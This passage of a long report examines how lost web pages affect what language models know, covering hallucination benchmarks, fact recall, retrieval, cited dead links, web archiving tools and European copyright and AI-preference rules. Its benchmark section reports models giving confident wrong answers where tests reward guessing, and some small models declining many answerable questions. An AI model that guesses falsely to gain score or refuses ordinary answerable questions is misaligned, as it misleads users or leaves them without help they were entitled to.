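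Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the topic with 32 works, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are at least twenty times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Part of the gap between topics comes from the task. The prompt required ten references and no commentary, so a model that could recall only four had no way to indicate this. Ten relevant references on rural school dropout would be almost a third of everything OpenAlex lists on it. The study also can't separate the effect of missing documents from other differences between topics, because nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on.

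Qwen3 8B, a small model with almost nothing to recall, used only 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Larger models could recall more obscure work. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The loss of a little-cited paper is therefore more likely to prevent a larger model from giving an answer it could otherwise have given.

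### Current scores when wrong answers cost points

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lets models decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used a program to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in 42 fields, including law, medicine and engineering. They kept questions that they judged only an expert could answer. One is about the heat content of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. Models have no web access and are told to answer only when confident.

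The net score is 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, so guessing raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 50% sure. The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right.

When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a harder one, which has 3,000 questions according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on the new set because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. Even so, the top score on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

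The published figures are enough to work out how often some models were right, were wrong or gave no answer. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and the hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that were answered wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If it got c percent right, it got 0.11 × (100 − c) percent wrong, so c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54. That gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of the table.

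| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

(Rounding makes the last row add up to 101%.)

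Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly of any model on the leaderboard, but when it lacked the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Gemini 4 Carbon answered somewhat fewer questions correctly and made about a fifth as many errors. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

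These results show that a model can lack a fact, such as one from a lost source, without giving a false answer about it. Kalai and colleagues blamed tests that reward guessing for much of the problem of false answers, and some developers now have models that mostly decline to answer when they don't know. But Artificial Analysis doesn't sort its questions by rarity, so the scores can't show whether Gemini 4 Carbon avoids false answers as well on the rarest facts as on others.

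Smaller models differ just as widely. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. But Llama described 30% falsely and Gemma 59%, because Llama declined to answer far more often.

Declining too often makes a model less useful. *Know2Guess* (2026) mixes questions that a model should answer with others that it should decline. Qwen3 8B declined every question it should have, but it also declined 36% of those it should have answered. Llama 3 8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have. The best small models mostly declined the right questions. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, declined 94% of the questions it should have. Of those it should have answered, it declined only 4%, but it got just 44% right.

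### Confidence on rare subjects

A model is more overconfident about rare subjects than popular ones if its confidence falls less than its accuracy does. Suppose its stated confidence is 90% on popular subjects, where its accuracy is 85%, and 80% on rare ones, where its accuracy is 40%. Its confidence is lower on rare subjects, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 5 points to 40.

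The tests above establish that accuracy falls with rarity, but none of them measures confidence at each level of rarity. Badhe and colleagues review mixed evidence on confidence. They report that models asked about rare subjects often give fluent, false answers instead of expressing doubt, and that heavy post-training can make confidence less reliable on rare facts. But they also describe post-trained models that learn to hedge or decline obscure questions, including harmless ones they might have answered correctly.

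Both habits appear in the small models above, which suggests that post-training strongly influences how a model handles gaps in its knowledge. Many models are probably more overconfident on rare subjects than on common ones, but we can't assume that all are.

Another piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked 700 sentences from model answers by hand and counted how often each sentence's subject and object appeared near each other in a large collection of text. When the pair never appeared together, 24% of the sentences were correct, compared with 81% when it appeared at least 20 times.

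The audit shows that the counts are useful for spotting errors, which is what Fan, Hao and colleagues wanted them for, but it gives little evidence about whether the errors concern rare subjects. The result fits the idea that models make things up about rare facts. However, a false sentence often pairs two unrelated things, such as a composer and a town he never visited, and such pairs are rare in any collection because they are false. A model that gets a famous person's birthplace wrong would also produce a sentence with a count near zero.

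### Stored facts that models fail to recall

When a model gets a fact wrong, the fact may have been missing from its training text, or the model may have learned it but be unable to produce it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test to tell these cases apart.

The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they had it continue the original passage from the point where the answer appears, or asked it a question right after the passage. They counted the fact as stored if most of eight attempts at either task were correct. Then they removed the passage and asked four ordinary questions, two about where Oasis first played and two about which band first played at the Boardwalk. They counted a model as knowing the fact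 only if it got most attempts right on all four.

The strongest of the 13 models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without time to reason before answering. A model's size mostly affects how many facts it stores. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion, while recall failures became more common.

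Models got rare facts wrong mainly because they failed to recall facts they had stored. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

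Multiplying the two rates shows that the model had stored and could recall about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. If it had stored rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the 60% would have risen only to 63%. Missing knowledge therefore accounts for three or four points of the 24-point gap on this test. Pages absent from the corpus can't explain the rest, because the model had learned those facts.

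When models designed to reason could write out their thoughts before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning added 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. So some of the errors that observers might attribute to lost sources disappear when a model can reason before answering.

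Training can also improve recall. Fan, Hao and colleagues trained six small models on question sets other than PopQA, rewarding correct final answers and sentences whose subject and object often appear together. Accuracy on PopQA rose by 8 points on average. Since the training hardly taught the models PopQA's answers, most of the gain probably came from facts they had already learned. Some of it may have come from guessing, because the training penalized refusals as heavily as errors.

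Many programs that turn a model's predictions into text discard the least likely next words at each step. Badhe and colleagues point out that the correct word for a rare fact may be among them.

Lost pages may contribute to some recall failures. The training experiments suggested that models can use a fact more flexibly after training on several different accounts of it. If a second account disappears before a crawler finds it, a model may store the fact from the first but be unable to recall it when a user phrases the question differently. Calderon and colleagues' method would count that as a recall failure, although the second account might have prevented it.

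### Facts that never make it into a test

WikiProfile, a test by Calderon and colleagues, covers only facts from Wikipedia, and they warn that these are fairly prominent. Their selection process favored prominent facts further. A program with access to Google Search tried to answer each question, and they dropped a fact if any of its questions seemed ambiguous or had several possible answers. Fewer than half of the 5,000 candidates remained. A fact that appears on a single obscure page would have been unlikely to pass.

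Tests of this kind can cover only facts that their makers can check against a reliable source. Artificial Analysis's program wrote its questions from current versions of authoritative sources, so those sources were online when it wrote them. PopQA's answers come from Wikidata, and Smith and colleagues could confirm a reference only if a database listed it. Nobody could mark an answer about a belt tension that disappeared with the engineer's website, unless somebody kept a copy of the page.

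The tests therefore measure how models handle rare facts that still have a source, so they probably understate the gaps in models' knowledge of the subjects that have lost the most pages. They also cannot show that a particular vanished page caused a particular wrong answer, which would take an experiment like the one outlined at the end of the previous section.

### Search as a substitute

Some people argue that this matters little because a model can look things up. Retrieval systems find passages in a collection of text and add them to the question before the model answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the gain from retrieval on PopQA, using Wikipedia as the collection and three ways of finding passages: BM25, Contriever and RPDR. BM25 is a long-established method that matches words. Contriever turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers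 are closest. RPDR is a version of Contriever that Zhang and colleagues trained further on questions about rare subjects.

| GPT-3.5 with | Rare subjects | Middle group | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 22.7% | 36.4% | 50.3% |
| BM25 | 30.5% | 31.8% | 42.6% |
| Contriever | 29.7% | 41.5% | 52.7% |
| RPDR | 41.4% | 42.9% | 52.1% |

The best method almost doubled accuracy on rare subjects and closed most of the gap with popular ones. This gain is far larger than would be expected from adding a few more pages to the training text, so it supports the reply.

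But even then GPT-3.5 got more than half of the rare questions wrong. The correct answer appeared in RPDR's first ten passages for 74.5% of rare questions. For the rest, GPT-3.5 received no passage containing the answer, even though the system searched all of Wikipedia. Names caused much of the trouble. For a question about the birthplace of Pope John XIX, Contriever's top result was a passage about John X, a present-day patriarch born in Syria. Of 50 reviewed questions for which RPDR failed to find the right passage, 72% involved names with unusual spellings or structure. Part numbers and trade terms might cause similar problems.

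The table also gives an idea of what happens when the needed page is unavailable. With BM25, GPT-3.5 scored almost 8 points lower on popular subjects than it did without retrieval. Irrelevant passages probably led it to wrong answers on questions it could answer without them, since BM25 found a passage with the correct answer for only 54% of these questions.

Much the same problem would arise if the right page had gone offline. The search tool would return the closest page that still exists, perhaps one about a different card sorter with a different belt tension. The model would need to detect that the page describes another machine and decline to answer. This is an inference from Zhang and colleagues' results, since they didn't test missing pages.

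Many web pages are missing or closed. Idahl and colleagues could download only about a third of their old German university pages again. A search tool that reads only live pages and obeys robots.txt would face similar losses on pages that old, unless its search engine had kept copies. It also cannot find a page that no search engine has indexed.

Search also depends on the model's existing knowledge. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has to understand the context and abbreviations in a question before it can search for the right thing. It must also recognize when it doesn't have the answer, since a model that is confident in a wrong belt tension may never run a search. For this reason, they suggest that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had little knowledge but often acknowledged its gaps, could suit a system that passes hard questions to a search tool.

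A model trained on an old crawl may have learned the engineer's belt tension from a page that is now dead, while a search of the live web would find nothing. Search is therefore a poor substitute for a model's stored knowledge on the subjects that link rot has affected most.

### Invented and dead links in answers

A model that cites sources may invent one or cite a real page that has since gone offline, and the two errors look alike to a reader.

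Models often invent references when they cite from memory, especially small models. In the study by Smith and colleagues, software could not match 42% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a real work, compared with 13% from the 405-billion-parameter model. Some other references named real works but gave the wrong year, journal or author. Leading closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.76 and 0.81 on the combined scale for accuracy and relevance.

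Smith co-founded the company that makes the checking software, so his four coauthors tested it without counting his ratings. They compared the software's results with human judgments on 288 references. The software never passed an invented reference as real, but it failed to confirm 17 references to real papers, and every one of these references contained at least one mistake. A model that gets some details wrong when citing an obscure paper can therefore appear to have invented the paper.

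Links to web pages also rot. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* found that 16% of the addresses cited in answers from 2023 were dead. Most of them had presumably worked when the answers were first collected. The test didn't include new citations from current models, so it can't show how often those models send readers to dead pages.

A checker can look for an old copy of a page to tell a dead link from an invented one. A copy in the Wayback Machine proves that the page existed, but a real page may have no copy, especially if few sites link to it. Macgregor and Davidson found dead repositories without a single snapshot. If a model learned about a thesis from one of those repositories and cited its address correctly, a checker could easily conclude that the model had invented the address.

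## Preservation efforts and what they recover

Archivists have tools for most of the ways a page can disappear, but most of these tools serve readers, who need one page at a time. Developers training a model need the text of millions of pages in bulk and some assurance that using it is legal. A tool can therefore help a reader who follows a dead link without adding anything to a training corpus.

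### Copying pages while they are online

The simplest tool is Save Page Now, the Wayback Machine's service for saving single pages. A visitor submits an address, and the service fetches the page right away and returns a permanent link to the copy. It protects only the pages that someone submits.

IndexNow is a protocol that lets a website notify search engines when it adds or changes a page. The Internet Archive now gets the same notices, and according to Bing's *Look How Far We've Come*, this lets it copy pages soon after they change. These notices should mainly help preserve pages that last only weeks, which a crawler that visits twice a year usually misses. The Archive also takes addresses from news-tracking projects and from the live feed of edits to Wikipedia. None of this would help much with a site that was finished years ago, such as a retired engineer's, because it has no changes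 to report.

These feeds supply far more addresses than the Archive can fetch. Garapati and Alam (2026), in *Pre-Crawl Prioritization and Seed Classification for Large-Scale Web Archiving*, worked with about 25 million addresses that arrived through IndexNow on one day in June 2025. They put the typical capacity of a large crawl at around 250,000 pages, which would be 1% of that list.

Their software decides which pages to fetch first without opening them. It scores each address on 42 features, such as its length, the number of folders in it and whether it ends in .gov (a good sign) or .xyz (a bad one). It also keeps a running reputation for each domain:

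new reputation = 0.9 × old reputation + 0.1 × average score of the latest batch

If a domain had a reputation of 0.2 and its latest pages averaged 0.8, its reputation would rise only to 0.26, so one unusual batch has little effect. The software also runs slower checks on one page from each of up to 6,500 domains at a time and adds the results to the domains' reputations.

Garapati and Alam tested the ranking by measuring how far it moved valuable pages up the list compared with a random order. Simple hand-written rules moved them 60% down, and the trained model moved them 255% up. But they counted a page as valuable if it had appeared in feeds that follow public events, so the model learned to favor pages like those. The engineer's notes on a cheap .xyz domain would probably rank near the bottom. They also propose predicting which pages are about to disappear, but they didn't test that or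 count how many more pages a crawler would save.

Site owners could do some of the archiving themselves. Yorulmazlar (2026), in *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving*, describes how a Pakistani school in Tehran moved to a new domain and dropped the old site's contents. Yorulmazlar, a former student, wrote a program that collected the links on the new site and submitted them to the Wayback Machine six times a day. It ran about 580 times between January and April 2026. Each run stopped after about four hours, but a full pass would have taken 10 to 12, so the program shuffled the links to give every part of the site a chance of being archived.

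The program saved some pages more than fifty times, and nobody checked whether the copies were complete. It also stopped without warning because GitHub, which ran it for free, disables scheduled programs after 60 days without activity in their code. Yorulmazlar didn't notice for 12 days, and concludes that website software should instead save the old version of a page whenever its owner changes it.

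A free plugin for WordPress, the software behind more than 40% of websites, helps preserve web pages. According to the Internet Archive, it scans a site, sends pages without an archived copy to be saved, and redirects visitors from dead links to archived pages. The owner has to install it, so it is most likely to protect sites that somebody still maintains.

Focused crawls collect deep pages that broad crawls miss. The German university crawl is the best measured example, since most of its German documents had no match in three large corpora. However, it covers only institutions that award doctorates, and Idahl and colleagues mention that its operators dropped e-learning systems and repositories during the crawl. A similar crawl for office machinery would need a list of starting sites, which collectors and retired engineers are most likely to have.

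### Repairing links after a page dies

The largest repair effort is on Wikipedia, where a program called InternetArchiveBot tests the outside links in articles. When a link keeps failing, the bot searches the Wayback Machine for a copy from around the time an editor cited the page and adds a link to it in the footnote. Together with a second bot, it has repaired more than 30 million links on hundreds of wikis, according to the Internet Archive.

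The 30 million figure covers only repaired links, and the Archive doesn't say how many dead links the bots couldn't repair because no copy existed. The repairs make existing copies much easier to find, which helps readers, but they save no new text. They add to training data only when a general crawler happens to follow the new links.

Software can sometimes find the new address of a page that has moved. FABLE, a research tool that the Archive mentions as a way to recover pages without an archived copy, looks for patterns in how a site changed its addresses. For example, if a museum moved several articles from addresses like "/item.php?id=214" to "/collection/214", FABLE could match a few old pages with their new locations, then apply the same rule to the museum's other dead links. In the early study of computer science papers mentioned above, a partly manual search left only 3% of the linked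 pages missing. Those papers cited fellow researchers, who are easier to track down than most authors, so a similar search would probably recover a smaller share of ordinary pages.

### Journals and government data

Libraries and publishers run separate systems to preserve scholarly articles. The oldest, LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), began at Stanford University around 1999. Each participating library keeps its own copy of journals it subscribes to. The libraries' computers regularly compare their copies and replace any damaged file with a good one from another library. If the publisher's site fails, readers can use their library's copy.

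CLOCKSS uses the same software for a shared archive that normally stays closed. When no publisher offers a journal any longer, CLOCKSS makes its articles free for everyone to read. Portico, another archive, opens a journal only to libraries that pay for its service. It does this when the publisher closes, stops offering the title or its back issues, or has a long website outage.

For training data, whether a crawler can reach an archive's copies matters more than how many articles the archive holds. An ordinary crawler can collect articles after CLOCKSS releases them, but it cannot reach Portico's copies. Neither archive releases a paywalled article while its publisher still offers it. If the engineer had written for a small society's journal, the society would also have had to sign up with one of these services before it closed. Eve's check of eight archives suggests that many small publishers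 never do.

Governments can order their data taken offline. After the change of administration in January 2025, US federal agencies took down thousands of web pages and some datasets, many of them on health, climate and gender. Librarians and data specialists formed the Data Rescue Project to coordinate copying. Harvard Law School's library, which had begun copying in 2024, published copies of more than 311,000 datasets, about 16 terabytes, listed on data.gov, the government's catalog. The End of Term Web Archive, which has crawled government websites around presidential transitions since 2008, was also running a large crawl.

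A count of copies doesn't show what share of the removed data survives. In February 2025 a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore pages, so some of the removals were temporary. Even a complete copy of the removed data might add little to language models, because most datasets are tables of numbers, which developers' filters tend to discard. The documents that explain how an agency collected its data are more useful as training text, but they are easy to overlook when the aim is to save the data files.

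### From web archive to corpus

Developers could recover lost pages from the Wayback Machine, but the Internet Archive works to prevent bulk downloading, so they need an agreement with it. High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT), a European academic project, has had one for years. It gets crawl files directly from the Archive and has permission to publish the text it extracts. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the dataset, notes that its authors knew of no other large text collection drawn from the Internet Archive.

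The current version, described in *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), is much larger. It combines 3.3 petabytes of crawls that the Internet Archive made between 2012 and 2020 with 57 Common Crawl releases, for a total of 7.2 petabytes. The resulting free corpus contains 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Some of the pages the Archive crawled must have gone offline since.

The HPLT 3.0 paper doesn't report how much of the final text came only from the Internet Archive. Comparing the dataset with FineWeb, which uses only Common Crawl, gives a rough idea at best. HPLT 3.0 has 126 billion tokens of Czech to FineWeb's 67 billion, but 52 billion tokens of Norwegian to FineWeb's 53 billion. The two projects also filter text differently, so the Archive's pages don't account for all of the extra Czech text.

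Oepen and colleagues trained small models on 100 billion tokens from each of four corpora. Models trained on MADLAD-400, an older and smaller corpus, did best in the comparison across seven languages, and those trained on HPLT 3.0 came second. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, the comparison reflects the average quality of each corpus's pages but not its size. It can't show whether the Archive's pages taught the models any facts that Common Crawl lacked. To test that directly, researchers could count the documents found only in the Archive's crawls and then ask models about them.

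The next additions could matter more for dead sites. Oepen and colleagues planned to add three petabytes from ArchiveBot, a tool that Archive Team's volunteers use to copy websites they fear will close. They also planned to publish the full set of documents they had before removing duplicates and filtering, about 500 terabytes, which would let other developers look for specialist pages that the usual filters reject.

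HPLT also has a workable way to respect the crawling preferences of sites that have gone offline. Its software collects every version of a site's robots.txt file that the Archive saved during a crawl, which could last several years, and excludes any page that one of those versions barred. The Apertus team instead used each site's rules as of January 2025, so it had no record of the preferences of sites that were offline by then. HPLT's rule would keep the engineer's pages if his robots.txt file had never barred crawlers while the site was up.

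### European rules on sharing a corpus

European copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive lets research organizations and institutions such as libraries mine any work they can lawfully access, even if the owner objects, and keep their copies for research. Article 4 covers anyone, including companies, but it allows the opt-outs described earlier, and users may keep their copies only as long as they need them for the mining.

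*Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026), based on eight interviews with people from European projects, found that projects that could use Article 3 often follow Article 4 instead. Publicly funded teams generally have to release models that businesses can use, and many doubt that Article 3 covers such models. PLLUM, a Polish project run entirely by research institutions, chose Article 4 for this reason. Following Article 4 is expensive because owners express opt-outs in many different ways. One interviewee said that filtering out works whose opt-outs are written as ordinary text would use up a significant part of the project's computing budget.

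Neither article clearly allows a team to give its corpus to others. One interviewee had hoped that the right to keep copies for verifying research would also justify publishing a corpus, but lawyers called that argument too weak. Drabczyk and Tarkowski cite HPLT as an example of the resulting waste. The project spent €6 million cleaning web crawls and produced 50 terabytes of text that it may not have the right to share.

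Anyone can download HPLT 3.0. Its makers claim no rights in the text, tell users to check the law in their own countries, and accept requests to remove pages. The German university corpus was subject to much the same law but was released only as a list of addresses. Outside developers can now download fewer than half of the documents at those addresses, so without a released copy they cannot get most of the text.

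Drabczyk and Tarkowski recommend a legal right to share corpora for scientific research. Some of their interviewees asked for a narrower right that would allow sharing only for checking results, peer review and tests for bias. The narrower right would help researchers find out what a model had learned from dead pages, but it wouldn't let another team train a new model on them.

### Open licences, library books and paid deals

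Some developers avoid the problem by using only text with a clear legal status. Pleias, a French company, trains its models on Common Corpus, about two trillion tokens of openly licensed and public-domain text. In 2025, another collection, the Common Pile, was large enough for researchers to train a model that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 of the same size. But the general benchmarks used in such comparisons are a poor measure of how well a model knows rare facts, as the training experiments showed.

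Openly licensed collections contain very little of what specialist websites lose. When Idahl and colleagues compared their German university documents with the openly licensed German Commons, they found a near-match for only 0.05% of the web pages and 0.10% of the PDFs. They compared whole documents, so they would have missed a chapter on a university page that also appears inside a complete book. Even so, German Commons seems unlikely to be able to replace the university pages.

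Strict rules also exclude sources that hardly anyone would object to using. The Dutch GPT-NL project left out Wikipedia because its licence requires derived works to carry the same licence, and lawyers disagree on whether a model is a derived work. GPT-NL searched Common Crawl for pages with a suitable open licence, then checked by hand for pages where the licence covered only a photograph. Such a search would include the engineer's notes if he had added a one-line open licence.

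Library books can fill other gaps. In 2025 Harvard's library released nearly a million public-domain books, about 242 billion tokens. Most are old because newer books are still under copyright. An American manual published with a copyright notice in 1965 stays protected until the end of 2060, so public-domain collections exclude most books about the engineer's sorter.

In June 2026, after two years of negotiation, Slovenia's National Library agreed to let the developers of the GaMS language models use its digitized books, including those still in copyright. The law requires publishers to deposit their works in the library, so its collection should include books from publishers that have since closed. In return, the developers must give the library the datasets they make, which it can offer to later research projects. Drabczyk and Tarkowski recommend this as a model for other countries. They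 give no figure for the amount of text.

Paid licences work only when a rights holder can sign. PLLUM needed a dedicated team to negotiate with publishers, and the licensed text was a small but especially good share of its training data. GPT-NL pays its suppliers a share of revenue based on how much text each one contributed and how much the project used. Such deals can open paywalled archives to a developer, but they are much less useful for an abandoned website whose owner has died, because finding the heirs would cost far more than a dozen pages are worth.

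A climate change project takes a cheaper approach to grey literature (reports that organizations publish outside journals and book publishers). Its software checks each site's robots.txt file, its terms of use and any copyright notice in the report. Depending on the legal risk, the project republishes either the full text or an abstract. It collects mainly from environmental nonprofits, which usually want people to read their reports. But one EU-funded project that had to share its results refused to let the climate project use them for training models.

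### Admitting archives but refusing AI training

A site can use robots.txt to admit the Internet Archive's crawler and bar those of AI companies. But the rule covers only who may fetch pages from the site, and does not indicate how the owner wants the Archive's copies to be used. Publishers who fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Wayback Machine therefore have a reason to block the Archive too.

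The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, is working on a signal that concerns use instead. The current draft, by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has three categories: training a generative AI model, giving a page to such a model as input, and search. A site could attach this line to its pages:

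```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

An archive could save the line with each page, so that a developer who later got the copy would know the owner had refused AI training. The draft has no category for archiving, so the line neither permits nor forbids it. In April 2026 the working group agreed to treat fetching a page and using it separately, which fits with letting an archive fetch a page while refusing its use for AI training.

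Some archives want explicit rules on how owners' preferences affect archiving. *AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions* (Zehta, 2026), written for Creative Commons, proposed letting organizations use a page for public archiving regardless of its owner's preferences, provided they keep those preferences with the page. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), one participant strongly objected that granting such exceptions goes beyond the group's mandate, and a more minimal text seemed to have broader support. Others said that cautious institutions, including web archives, need clear guidance that the signals don't cancel their existing legal rights. Zehta's draft was due to expire on October 24, and the September version of the main draft doesn't include the exception.

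The main draft has made slow progress. An earlier version failed its last call, the final round of comments within the group, which put the work "back to square one", according to a session summary (IETF, 2025). The group then aimed to finish by August 2026. The September draft still carries a notice that it doesn't reflect a consensus, and the group was using its mailing list to discuss a possible meeting in February 2027 (IETF, 2026).

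Not all archivists want such a standard. Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive, wrote the message about the Library of Congress's unwanted robots.txt rule, *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*. He used the case to argue that robots.txt files are often out of date and should not become law, and he asked the group not to "add any AI features into this standard".

Under the draft, whoever receives a preference decides whether to follow it, so a publisher that expects AI companies to ignore its preference gains little by stating it. A preference would have more force in the European Union, where a machine-readable opt-out can be legally binding. At best, preferences would persuade some publishers to let the Wayback Machine archive their pages again. Those pages would survive for readers, but developers who respect the preferences would still leave them out of training data.

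### Consent, privacy, cost and reliance on one archive

Web archives copy pages without asking first and rely on owners to object. Idahl and colleagues point out that authors who put pages online haven't necessarily agreed to their redistribution or use in training. Asking every author first would respect that, but it would exclude almost every dead site because there is often nobody left to ask. HPLT follows the rules a site had when the crawler visited and removes pages on request, which seems the better compromise for these sites.

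Preservation can also keep personal details that people had reason to think were gone. A university may delete a former employee's phone number from its staff page, but an old crawl may still have it. An automatic check flagged personal information on 11% of the German web pages in the university corpus, compared with 9% in two broad web corpora. HPLT marks the personal information its software finds, and it drops documents that contain leaked passwords or similar credentials. Such software misses some cases, and once a model has trained on a person's details, deleting the page doesn't remove them from the model.

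Extracting text from a focused archive is fairly cheap. Idahl and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to read 15 million PDF files, or 2.4 seconds per file. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost about $30,000. They saved a lot by first removing identical files from the 85 million PDF captures in the crawls. Long-term storage, legal advice and negotiations with rights holders are harder to automate and probably cost more for small projects.

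Most of the web tools described here depend on the Internet Archive. If the Wayback Machine closed, millions of repaired Wikipedia links would immediately break again. A cyberattack took it offline for days in October 2024, and beSpacific's *Way Back Machine and delayed indexing of pages* (2025) reports another outage in November 2025, after network equipment failed. Archive Team's *Internet Archive* reports that a second copy of the collection, at the Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt, went down in spring 2023, except for its home page. LOCKSS avoids this weakness for journals by keeping copies at many libraries, but the web has no equivalent on the Archive's scale.

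beSpacific also quotes Mark Graham's explanation for a drop in visible captures, which was that the Archive's indexes "have not been keeping up with our archiving". A saved page that isn't yet in the index looks the same as one that nobody saved, so audits that look up addresses may count some surviving pages as lost.

The table lists what each measure has recovered. "Not measured" means that there is no known figure for the pages or text it saved.

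| Measure | Kind of loss | Measured yield | Available for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save Page Now | A page that somebody expects to disappear | Not measured | Not in bulk |
| IndexNow and other feeds | Pages that appear and vanish between crawls | Not measured | Not in bulk |
| Ranking addresses before a crawl | Pages missed for lack of crawling capacity | Better ranking of news-related pages; pages saved not measured | Not in bulk |
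| Archiving by site owners | Redesigns and changes of domain | About 580 runs on one site; completeness not measured | Not in bulk |
| Focused crawls | Deep pages that broad crawls miss | 88% of German university documents had no match in three large corpora | Depends on sharing rules |
| Wikipedia repair bots | Dead links to pages with a copy | More than 30 million links; no new text | Rarely |
| Finding moved pages | Links broken by a new address | Missing pages cut to 3% in one early study | Yes, if the site allows crawlers |
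| LOCKSS, CLOCKSS and Portico | Failure of a publisher | 58% of sampled works in at least one of eight archives, including these | Only after an open release |
| Rescue of US government data | Removal by order | More than 311,000 datasets copied; share of removed data not measured | Yes, but mostly tables |
| HPLT 3.0 | Pages that died or that Common Crawl missed | 30 trillion tokens; share found only in the Archive not measured | Yes, at the user's legal risk |
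| Openly licensed and library-book corpora | Text withheld over legal doubts | Trillions of tokens; share of lost pages not measured | Yes |
| Licences and library agreements | Paywalls and undigitized or closed collections | Not measured | Only to the parties, in most cases |
| Signals that refuse training only | Sites that block archives over AI | Not measured; no agreed standard | No, by design |
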